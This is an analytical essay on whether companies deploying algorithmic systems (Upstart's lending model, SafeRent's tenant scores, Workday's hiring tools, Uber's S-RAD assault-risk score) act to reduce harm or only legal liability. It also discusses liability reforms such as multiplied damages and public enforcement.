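A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will keep Model A, while one that accepts a loss of 0.3 percentage points can use Model C, which approves another 8% of the second group. The result of the search therefore depends mostly on how much accuracy the lender will give up, and the lender makes that choice before any court does.

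A company searching for a less discriminatory model also has to decide when to stop, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that the company keep training models as long as the expected reduction in the gap between groups is large enough to justify the cost. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well as variations on one type.

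### Where Upstart and its monitor disagreed

The best public record of such a search concerns Upstart, whose software assesses consumer loans for banks and investors using unusual data, including applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center alleged that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions more than it charged similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It also agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model and publish the results.

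Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, found no sign that any single variable was a proxy for race. But it found that the ratio of approval rates for Black and white applicants was below 0.90, the stricter threshold it had chosen for starting a search for alternative models. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of these alternatives with Upstart's existing model.

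| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its direct revenue. The banks and investors would have borne the expected loss, and they could have taken their money elsewhere. The profit figures are calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, so any alternative with different predictions may look less profitable than it is.

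The monitor considered Model 2 accurate enough because its error was within 10 points of the existing model's, which was roughly the uncertainty in that model's own score. Upstart rejected this standard and compared the two models directly to see whether Model 2 was less accurate. Suppose the existing model has an error of 1,000 points, give or take 10, and an alternative is 5 points worse on every sample of borrowers. Upstart would find a definite loss of accuracy, but the monitor would accept the alternative because 1,005 lies between 990 and 1,010.

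Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference, but a real difference can still be too small to matter to a lender. The monitor's range doesn't show whether a difference matters either. The monitor estimated that testing on more samples would have narrowed the range to about 5 points, without changing the borrowers or the money at stake. Its better evidence came from a test on later loans, in which an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had used some of the later data to build that alternative, and nobody knows whether the applicants Upstart rejected would have repaid.

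Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on whether a fairer model must be equally accurate to be adopted. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) warns that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, and that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its own approach could still reduce gaps substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search for fairer models whenever the ratio falls below 0.90. But it planned to use its newest technique, in which a second model looks for disparities and pushes the first to reduce them, mainly when the ratio is below 0.80. Upstart attributed this to operating costs. A lender with a ratio of 0.82 would therefore usually get a less powerful search than one with a ratio of 0.78, as one would expect if a company put its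 effort where the legal risk is greatest.

The monitor had to estimate applicants' race because Upstart's data didn't record it. The estimates were too unreliable for multiracial and Native American applicants, so the monitor did not test results for those groups.

### A tenant score that disappeared

Lawsuits can change a product more bluntly. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, lost an apartment after the landlord received a low score for her from the screening company SafeRent Solutions. She and other applicants sued in 2022. They alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, through which the government pays most of the rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed claims against the company to proceed.

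SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, denying wrongdoing, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers unless an outside organisation had validated the score. This is one of the few cases in which a lawsuit over an automated decision system plainly led to the removal of a feature. The change covers the plaintiffs and similar applicants nationwide. It doesn't cover poor tenants without vouchers, and landlords can still read a voucher holder's credit report and reject her themselves. The settlement alone doesn't show whether more voucher holders found homes.

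### *Mobley v. Workday*

A much larger case concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use to manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

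Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", arguing that each customer turns on and configures the features and that the customer's recruiters choose whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

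That last comparison is weak because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would show how often this happens, and to whom. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over did not include it. If so, the missing data makes a case hard to prove, but it is not evidence that older applicants were treated fairly.

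Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or ordered the company to change it. If she breaks up the group, applicants would have to sue individually over jobs they might not have got anyway. Few lawyers would take such a case for a share of the award, so Workday's expected liability would fall sharply even if its software stayed the same.

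### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and post a summary. The audit must report selection ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, so it would reveal the problem in the four-group example. It doesn't cover age or disability. The law sets no passing score, but an employer that posts a ratio of 0.72 gives plaintiffs' lawyers useful evidence for the first step of a lawsuit.

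For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers' websites for these audits. They found them on 18 sites, fewer than 5%. They couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, a phrase the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters give a score no more weight than anything else, conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. Outsiders can't tell that employer from one that doesn't use AI or one that is ignoring the law.

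The penalties do little to discourage employers from interpreting the law in their own favor. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives a maximum of $1,500 a day for each violation. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a year would be $547,500, but if the chance of a fine is 1%, the expected fine is only $5,475. A bad audit could cost the employer far more. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

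The few audits that employers post are also a poor guide to hiring software in general, because employers with bad results have more reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them and that they needn't post anything.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). That September the EEOC planned to close workers' disparate impact complaints, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Representative Bobby Scott cited in a letter to the agency. The regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission later gave up such cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

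The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 went further and called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Under its standard, an employer could justify a practice by showing only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An alternative would count only if it were equally effective, and an employer could reject one whose cost or effectiveness was "reasonably debatable". The opinion is about employment, but if courts had applied the same standard to lending, Upstart would have had little difficulty rejecting Model 2.

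The opinion's reasoning could also threaten the adjustments hiring vendors make to their models. Under that reasoning, even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The opinion relies on a Supreme Court case in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters had done best. A vendor could reply that it changes its model before anyone applies, so nobody loses a result they have already earned. Courts have not settled the question, and a cautious lawyer may now see legal risk both in adjusting the model and in leaving it alone.

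The opinion does not bind judges. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, so it does not affect the 15,000 age claims against Workday. The EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability will remain after the guidelines are withdrawn. But workers may find disparate impact harder to prove, since the EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforce.

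Some states have continued to act against discrimination involving AI. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over allegations that its lending model disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

The retreat is a natural experiment on why companies test their models. Testing should have declined since April 2025 if companies did it mainly to satisfy federal agencies, but not if they did it mainly because of private lawsuits, states or customers. It remains unclear whether vendors have dropped their tests or model searches, and a company that had done so would have little reason to announce it.

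Stopping these calculations also carries legal risk. The National Law Review notes that the same statistics can support a claim of intentional discrimination, so a company that doesn't calculate them may first see them in a plaintiff's expert report. But a company that finds a ratio of 0.72 and does nothing has created a document much like GM's memo on fuel fires. A regulator could learn more by asking vendors which models they tested and rejected before and after April 2025, and how much accuracy they were willing to lose each time.

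## How to tell whether a system reduces harm or only liability

A company trying to avoid lawsuits will often build the same system as one trying to avoid hurting people. Their designs should differ where a serious harm costs the company little or a minor one costs it a lot. An investigator can look for such harms and check which ones the company works to prevent. If it works mainly on those that people sue over, that is evidence that it chose the design to reduce what it pays.

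### Seven steps

1. List every harm the system can do, including harms nobody can sue over. A driverless taxi ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything, as two former safety managers at Lyft point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026). Anyone can interview the people affected, but complaints and incident reports usually stay with the company and its regulator. Expensive work on a harm that never leads to claims would count against the liability explanation.

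2. Estimate the expected liability for each harm, then rank the harms by that figure and by the damage they do. Companies and insurers have the claim rates and payments, while outsiders must estimate them from court records and surveys. The liability explanation is in trouble if the company spends most on the worst harms even when they cost it little.

3. Find the thresholds, defaults and handovers that decide who bears each harm. The company has the settings, the log of changes and the costs it assumed for each kind of mistake. Regulators and plaintiffs can demand these, and outsiders can test how the product behaves. A setting that prevents harm but leaves the company with more of the blame counts against the explanation.

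4. Compare measures based on fault with measures that count all harm, as Waymo's liability claims and injury crashes allow. Insurers have the claims, and regulators or hospitals may have the injuries. If both fall by similar amounts, the company isn't merely shifting blame.

5. Compare the same system across places or dates with different law. The law is public, but usually only the company knows which settings it used where. If they stayed the same after the law changed, or changed long before it, liability probably did not determine them. A company may run one version everywhere because that is cheaper, so dates are usually more informative than places. For hiring software, the federal retreat on disparate impact provides such a date.

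6. Break the results down by income, age, race and access to a lawyer. Hospitals and benefit agencies have some of this information, but a car company knows little about the pedestrians near its cars, so researchers may have to link injury records to census data. If people who rarely sue are as well protected as everyone else, that counts against the explanation. A gap doesn't prove it, since poor training data can also cause one.

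7. Read the internal records. Courts and regulators can order a company to produce them, and journalists rely on leaks and unsealed filings. The strongest evidence against the explanation would be a company adopting a safety measure after its lawyers warned that the measure would increase its liability.

Here is how the first two steps might look for an invented driverless taxi company.

| Harm | Yearly loss to everyone | Company's expected liability |
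|---|---|---|
| Delaying ambulances | $3 million | $0.1 million |
| Hitting other cars | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| Leaving passengers somewhere unsafe | $1 million | $0.2 million |

Liability would not easily explain why a company assigned most of its engineers to the problem with ambulances, but it could explain why the company ignored it. In that case, the investigator would still have to rule out that the problem was harder to solve.

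Legal privilege limits the last step. It protects confidential requests for legal advice and the answers to them, and a related rule protects most documents a company prepares for a lawsuit. Neither rule makes the underlying facts secret, and an engineer's report does not become privileged because a lawyer received a copy. But a company can have its lawyers commission a risk analysis from the start, which may make it privileged, so not finding one in the files proves little. A document that is found may, like the Ivey memo, never have affected a design.

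### Patients who could not sue

The fifth step assumes that people behave differently when their liability changes. Economists have tested this in several settings, though not yet with AI. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains that good tests are rare because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar ones can't.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the American military's health system.

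| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member | Can sue | Can sue |

Simply comparing soldiers with their families, or military hospitals with civilian ones, would be misleading because they differ in other ways. The researchers also used closures of base hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian care. Soldiers and family members both changed hospitals, but only the soldiers gained the right to sue. Suppose spending per patient then rose by $900 for soldiers and $400 for family members. The $400 would reflect the change of hospital, and the remaining $500 would be the effect of the right to sue.

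Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call this evidence suggestive. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

Liability therefore seems to have changed what doctors did without making patients measurably safer, as one would expect if doctors want to test people whose risk is tiny. But injuries from negligence are rare, so a small increase could have gone undetected. The 5% is also a poor guide to how AI companies would respond, because a doctor can order one more scan for a single patient, while a vendor who changes an alarm's threshold changes it for thousands.

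### No-fault insurance and road deaths

Under no-fault car insurance, injured people collect from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and the law limits their right to sue the other driver. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted no-fault laws or made insurance compulsory.

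A state might change its law because its roads were already becoming more dangerous, which would make the law look deadlier than it was. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the law or the number of insured drivers but have no other connection with road deaths. They based their estimates only on the differences in law or insurance that came from these factors. The results depend on the assumption that no other connection exists.

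Cohen and Dehejia estimated that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that insurance itself increased deaths through moral hazard. NBER's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the effect of no-fault laws at about 10%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Liability seems to have affected drivers even though careless driving already puts their own lives at risk. A company's managers don't face that physical risk when its cars crash, so they might respond to liability more strongly than drivers did. But fear of bad publicity or regulators could already be making them careful, which would leave liability with less effect. We can't tell which effect is larger for software from data that end in 1998.

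### Plastics makers and medical implants

Liability can also determine which products exist. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sharp rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell substantially compared with innovation in technologies that the rise did not affect, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

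The suppliers presumably earned little from implants, so they could do without that business. An AI developer that earned little from hospitals might likewise stop selling to them after a few large lawsuits, which would hurt the companies that build medical tools on its models. The study measured innovation and not health, so it is unclear whether patients would be better off.

Galasso and Luo's later study of lawsuits over medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, is more encouraging. It found that innovation declined in the affected device categories, but the decline didn't spread to other categories and companies' patenting didn't slow. The lawsuits also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. Two regulatory changes greatly affected the chance of a lawsuit, one to how much the public could learn about injuries and the other to whether federal law overrode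 state law. Someone investigating a medical AI tool could use the date of either kind of change in the fifth step.

New technology may fare worse than these devices did. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find innovative products harder to assess than familiar ones, so liability could hold back a product that is safer than what it replaces. The judges who awarded more against a driverless taxi than against a human driver for the same injury give this worry some support.

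### Is product liability worth its cost?

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that for many widely sold products, lawsuits probably cost more than they are worth, even if they make the products safer. Buyers already avoid products that hurt people, and regulators already set safety rules, so liability may add little safety. On average, it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses to get one dollar to a victim.

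Suppose lawsuits over a product bring victims $10 million a year and cost another $10 million in legal expenses. If deterrence were the only benefit, the lawsuits would have to prevent at least $10 million of harm a year to justify the legal expenses, not counting harm that customers and regulators would have prevented anyway. At $2.5 million an injury, that is four injuries a year.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argue that sceptics of product liability come "nowhere near" proving that it adds nothing to safety, and that they overlook other benefits of letting victims sue. Goldberg and Zipursky are best known for the view that tort law lets people who have been wronged hold the wrongdoer to account, which a calculation of accidents prevented leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*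 that they had aimed to replace the usual confidence in product liability with scepticism.

The dispute is largely about how well customers and regulators already push companies to prevent harm. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak, a condition that fits much of the AI in this field better than it fits an ordinary consumer product. A rejected job applicant did not buy the screening software, and a patient does not choose the hospital's alarm. But their point about legal expenses still applies, especially to small losses such as a wrongly denied $100 test, where a lawsuit would cost far more than the victim lost.

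### Uber's score for risky pairings

Lawsuits have forced Uber to reveal far more about a safety algorithm than most companies do. Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD) scores each possible pairing of driver and rider from 0 to 1 for the risk of sexual assault. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, traced the algorithm's history through interviews, internal documents and court records, many of them sealed. In 2016 Uber's data scientists concluded that safety incidents were rare but predictable. An early model used 43 predictors, including complaints about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup.

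In a 2018 test in Los Angeles, Uber's system correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults. That figure means little unless we also know what share of trips the system flagged, because flagging 15% of trips at random would also catch about 15% of assaults. By 2022 Uber was using the system across the United States.

The list of harms depends heavily on who compiles it. Uber's safety reports covered 12,522 serious sexual assaults from 2017 to 2022, but Steel found that 400,181 trips in those years had led to a report of sexual assault or misconduct. Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that most of the reports concerned comments, flirting or staring, that most had not been audited, and that they came from 6.3 billion trips. She wrote that the most serious assaults occurred on about one trip in 5 million. According to The Copper Courier,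 plaintiffs have since used Uber's data to count more than 558,000 reports between 2017 and 2024.

A complete list of harms would also include leaving a rider outside a bar at two in the morning because the software refused every available driver, which seldom leads to a lawsuit.

### What an assault costs Uber

By May 2026 Uber faced more than 3,100 sexual assault cases in federal court and 500 in California's state courts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facing an existential threat* (2026). If every case concerned one of the 12,522 assaults in the safety reports, 29% of the victims would have sued. The cases also cover other years and less serious conduct, so the true rate may be much lower, but it is presumably higher than the rate researchers found for negligent injuries in hospitals, which was 2.5% or less.

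The cost of a claim is harder to estimate. The courts chose a few cases to try first, as a guide to what the others might be worth.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| California state court, 2025 | Uber not liable |
| Federal, Arizona, February 2026 | $8.5 million |
| Federal, North Carolina, April 2026 | $5,000 |
| Federal, Texas plaintiff, 2026 | Settled before opening statements, amount undisclosed |

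The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2026) records the $5,000 verdict, and Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reports the settlement. The three verdicts average $2.8 million, but their median is $5,000. Uber's lead lawyer told Bloomberg Law that the company was "in no way deterred" (*Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts*, 2026).

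The jury awarded the $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, who said that her Uber driver had raped her in 2023, when she was 19. Her lawyers had asked for $24 million in compensation and $120 million in punitive damages (JURIST, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case*, 2026). The jury found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent", which means roughly that Uber had led riders to believe he was acting for the company. It did not find Uber negligent or its safety systems defective (Grantham-Philips and Golden, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*, 2026). Uber said the verdict showed that it had acted responsibly, and it planned to appeal.

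A company's incentives depend on the legal basis for its liability. If Uber pays only when it was careless, better procedures and better records can both reduce the bill. If it pays because the driver seemed to act on its behalf, careful procedures are no defence, so it has to reduce the bill by preventing assaults or changing how riders see its drivers. Courts disagree on whether Uber should be liable for its drivers' acts in this way. A state judge in California ruled that it could not be liable for its drivers' intentional wrongs, while a federal judge, Charles Breyer, left that possibility open, according to Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases*. Driving accidents are a separate matter. In September 2026 an arbitrator held Uber liable for a driver's negligence and awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died on a California highway,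 according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026).

### A better match or no ride

Uber gave Dean's trip a score of 0.81, above the late-night average for Phoenix, and did not tell her. Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reports that Uber's threshold for blocking a trip varies by city and time of day. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score is not a probability of assault and is useful only for comparing possible matches. Wong also said that it does not factor in the driver's gender or past complaints against the driver. The model Steel described did use complaints, so Uber may have dropped them from later versions.

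According to a 2024 internal document reported by Steel, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Nilles answers that blocking every late-night request from a bar would encourage people to drive drunk or walk home. Uber instead uses the score to look for a better match, such as an experienced driver with good feedback from late-night riders.

One of Dean's lawyers suggested that blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores could prevent half of all reported assaults. If so, a trip in that group is five times as risky as the average trip. With the most serious assaults at one in 5 million trips overall, the risk in that group would be one in a million. If the $8.5 million award measures the harm, the expected harm is

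$8.5 million ÷ 1,000,000 = $8.50 per trip.

Blocking a trip would then do more good than harm only if losing the ride cost the rider less than $8.50, which is doubtful late at night. But matching her with a driver who halved the risk would be worth $4.25, or about eight minutes of waiting if she values her time at $30 an hour. If Uber expected to pay for only one such assault in ten, the same match would save the company about 43 cents, which is worth less than a minute of her time. Counting lesser and unreported assaults would justify a longer wait. The calculation supports Uber's refusal to block whole categories of trips, but it doesn't show whether the company makes riders wait long enough for a safer driver.

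Evidence that the system reduces harm comes mainly from Uber. Nilles credits it with a 10% fall in the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct, as part of a 44% fall in serious assaults from 2017 to 2022. These are counts of reports, not lost lawsuits, so they pass the test in step four. They can still miss unreported incidents, which Uber's employees have acknowledged are probably common.

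### Cameras and women drivers

The dates are some evidence against the liability explanation for S-RAD. Uber stopped forcing sexual misconduct claims into arbitration in 2018, which led to thousands of lawsuits, but its data scientists had begun the work at least two years earlier. Bad publicity is a likelier reason they started, although claims in arbitration also cost money.

Uber's other decisions are consistent with avoiding a different legal cost, that of having its drivers treated as employees. According to Steel, Uber staff concluded in 2017 that cameras recording every trip by default would be feasible and cost-effective, and would reduce misconduct. Uber decided not to require them, largely because a requirement conflicted with its business model. Its drivers are independent contractors, and the more equipment Uber makes them use, the more they look like employees, to whom it would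 owe a minimum wage and overtime. Nilles told Steel that practical problems and privacy mattered just as much.

Uber also found that pairing women riders with women drivers made trips much safer. It introduced the option in Saudi Arabia in 2019 but held it back in the United States, where it worried about political reaction and about lawsuits, including discrimination suits, that it estimated could cost more than $100 million. At $8.5 million for each assault, preventing 12 assaults would outweigh a $100 million loss. If Uber expected to pay for only one assault in ten, it would have to prevent about 118 for the feature to pay for itself.

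In this case, the feared lawsuits were over the safety measure, not the harm it would prevent. An investigator who looked only at what assaults cost Uber would miss that. Nilles says the company took time to work through legal and cultural questions and build a reliable service.

Uber announced American tests of the option in July 2025. In November 2026 it began letting riders request a driver who records trips, starting in Baltimore, Raleigh, Indianapolis and St. Louis (Chen, 2026, *Uber now lets riders request drivers who are recording their trips*). Both changes followed the wave of lawsuits, but they also followed years of bad press and Lyft's launch of a similar feature for women. Researchers could compare reports in those four cities with reports elsewhere, if they allow for the chance that drivers who agree to record were already safer.

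### Who can see the scores

An internal Uber brainstorming document on safety standards from 2021 said the goal was to "protect the company and set the tolerable risk level", which a plaintiff's lawyer could quote against the company. Nilles told Steel that no level of sexual assault is tolerable and has written that such messages were old and out of context. The brainstorming document doesn't show how Uber set any threshold.

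The settings themselves would be better evidence. In *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026), Breyer required Uber to disclose the score for each new plaintiff's trip, the day and night thresholds, and the scores, genders and waiting times of the other available drivers. The order also covers at least 200 existing cases. With data from enough trips, an expert could check whether the thresholds vary with each city's assault rate or with each state's liability law. In September he also ruled that Uber must answer questions about when it expanded its background checks, according to the Daily Journal's *Uber must face questions over timing of expanded driver background checks* (2026).

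Very few people will see the answers. The court's *Protective Order* (2023) lets either side mark documents as confidential or for lawyers' eyes only. Bloomberg Law's *Attorney in Uber Assault Cases Fined $30,000 for Data Misuse* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer had to pay Uber that amount for using such documents in an unrelated car accident case. The court has asked Uber how it preserved its S-RAD data, according to a *Stipulation re Extension of Time for Uber to Respond to Court Inquiry* (2026). The disclosures cover only people who sued and leave out riders' income and race, so they can't show whether the system protects other riders equally well.

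Uber also has to reveal whether each trip belonged to a "holdout group", in which it took no action on the scores. If it chose those trips at random, comparing them with the rest could show how many assaults the system prevents. But the plaintiffs' sample is too small for that comparison. Suppose a tenth of all trips were in the holdout group and the system cuts assaults by 10%. Among 200 assaults, about 22 would then come from the holdout group, compared with 20 if the system had no effect, and chance could easily produce that difference. Uber could run the comparison on hundreds of thousands of reports, and so could a regulator with the power to demand its data.

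## Changing the law and the insurance so that cost follows harm

A reform that closes only one gap between a harm and its cost to the company can leave the company's decision unchanged. The table illustrates this with the invented company from the first section, which turned down a $3 million software change. It lists how much the change would save the company under different reforms.

| Reform | What it alters | Company's yearly saving |
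|---|---|---|
| None | | $0.94 million |
| Class actions covering every victim | Half of victims claim → all do | $1.88 million |
| Strict liability | Company pays on 70% of claims → all | $1.3 million |
| Full value for each injury | Payment of $1.2 million → $2.5 million | $1.85 million |
| Multiplied damages | Payment of $1.2 million → $3.43 million | $2.5 million |
| Full value, then multiplied | Payment of $1.2 million → $7.14 million | $5.1 million |

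Only the last row would persuade the company to make the change.

### Multiplying the damages

If a company pays for half of the harm it does, a court can restore its incentive by doubling each award. In general, the award should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay for it. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham and gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak. A change to its operations would reduce the damage a leak causes from $6 million to $5 million, which prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable, the change saves it only $2,500. Multiplying damages by four raises the saving to $10,000.

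American courts could use punitive damages to make a company's costs match the harm it causes, but they mostly look at how badly the defendant behaved. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) would impose them on a company that had escaped liability before, even if it had done nothing outrageous.

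Craswell thinks a multiplier is almost never necessary, because careless firms are also more likely to lose. Suppose the change in his example also lowers the chance of liability from 25% to 20%. The firm's expected payments fall from $15,000 to $10,000, so doubling the damages is enough. If the chance fell to 10%, ordinary damages would suffice, and quadrupled damages would lead the firm to spend up to $40,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm.

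This objection is strong for car crashes, where sensor records help a court tell good driving from bad. It is weaker for denied insurance claims, because whether a patient appeals depends much more on her health and knowledge than on how careless the insurer was. But the multiplier for denied claims would be absurdly large. If wrongly denied patients appealed and won at the rates reported for HealthCare.gov plans, it would be about 900, and a patient denied a $100 test would collect $90,000.

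The U.S. Constitution is also an obstacle to multiplying damages. The Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, who are the people a multiplier is meant to account for. The Court has also indicated that single-digit multiples of compensation are more likely to be constitutional, but at the 2.5% claim rate for negligent injuries in Utah and Colorado hospitals, the multiplier would be at least 40. A legislature would probably have more freedom than a jury. Congress, for example, wrote triple damages into antitrust law.

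A single multiplier for everyone would make unequal treatment worse. In the delivery van example, tripling every award would also triple what the company saves by choosing the more dangerous route through the poor district, from $6,840 a year to $20,520. To avoid this, courts would have to use a higher multiplier for people who rarely sue. Craswell found that few legal systems, if any, adjust multipliers case by case.

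### Enforcing claims that nobody makes

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone a company treated in the same way. It helps people who would never have found a lawyer alone, and it works well for small losses from a common cause, such as a tenant score, but badly for physical injuries, whose causes and costs differ from person to person. Critics usually object that lawyers may accept a small settlement that pays them well and the members little. Companies can also prevent class actions by putting arbitration clauses in their terms, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2011. Congress can change that, and in 2022 it let victims of sexual assault and harassment opt out of such clauses. Class actions wouldn't help patients in employer health plans much unless Congress also changed the benefits law that limits what they can recover.

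Public enforcement doesn't need a claimant. Suppose a health insurer denies a million claims a year, worth $500 each on average. A regulator pays doctors to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen denials, which costs about $33,000, and they find that 50 were wrong. The regulator could then charge the insurer for an estimated 50,000 wrong denials, or $25 million. Because of chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about $18 million to $32 million. Reviewing 10,000 denials would cost about $333,000 and narrow the range to $23 million to $27 million. Medicare already recovers overpayments from doctors similarly, by checking a sample of their bills and scaling up the result.

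Government enforcement would do most for old, ill and poorly informed patients, because they can benefit without filing anything. Its main weakness is that a new administration can stop it within months, as the federal retreat on disparate impact shows. Private plaintiffs can keep suing even then.

### One value for every life

Courts could put the same value on every death, or on every year of life lost, whatever the victim earned. The families of children, retired people, the unemployed and low earners would gain most, because they would receive more compensation and lawyers would have a reason to take their cases.

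The strongest objection is that compensation should match the actual loss. A surgeon's family has lost more income than a retired cleaner's, and may have a larger mortgage. But what the company pays doesn't have to equal what the victim receives. Craswell points out that a payment deters about as well whether it goes to the victim or the state. In the earlier example of the two injuries, the surgeon's loss came to $1.6 million and the cleaner's to $700,000. The company could pay $2 million in each case, with $400,000 from the surgeon's case and $1.3 million from the cleaner's going to a public fund. The lawyer's fee would have to be a share of the full $2 million, or the cleaner would still struggle to find a lawyer.

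Valuing years of life instead of lives would favour the young. A victim with 15 years left would count for a fifth as much as a child with 75 years left. In an analysis of air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger people, but it dropped the approach in 2003 after protests.

Equal values also cost more. In the driverless taxi example, they would raise each passenger's yearly payment for injury costs from $54 to $90. Some passengers might reasonably prefer a cheaper ride with less cover, but the pedestrians the taxi hits have no say in that choice.

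### Paying regardless of fault

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose that manufacturers pay into a fund that compensates people injured in crashes involving highly automated vehicles, regardless of fault. The fund would replace lawsuits against the manufacturers. This is enterprise liability, in which a business pays for the injuries its activity causes as a cost of operating. The scheme would begin once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road.

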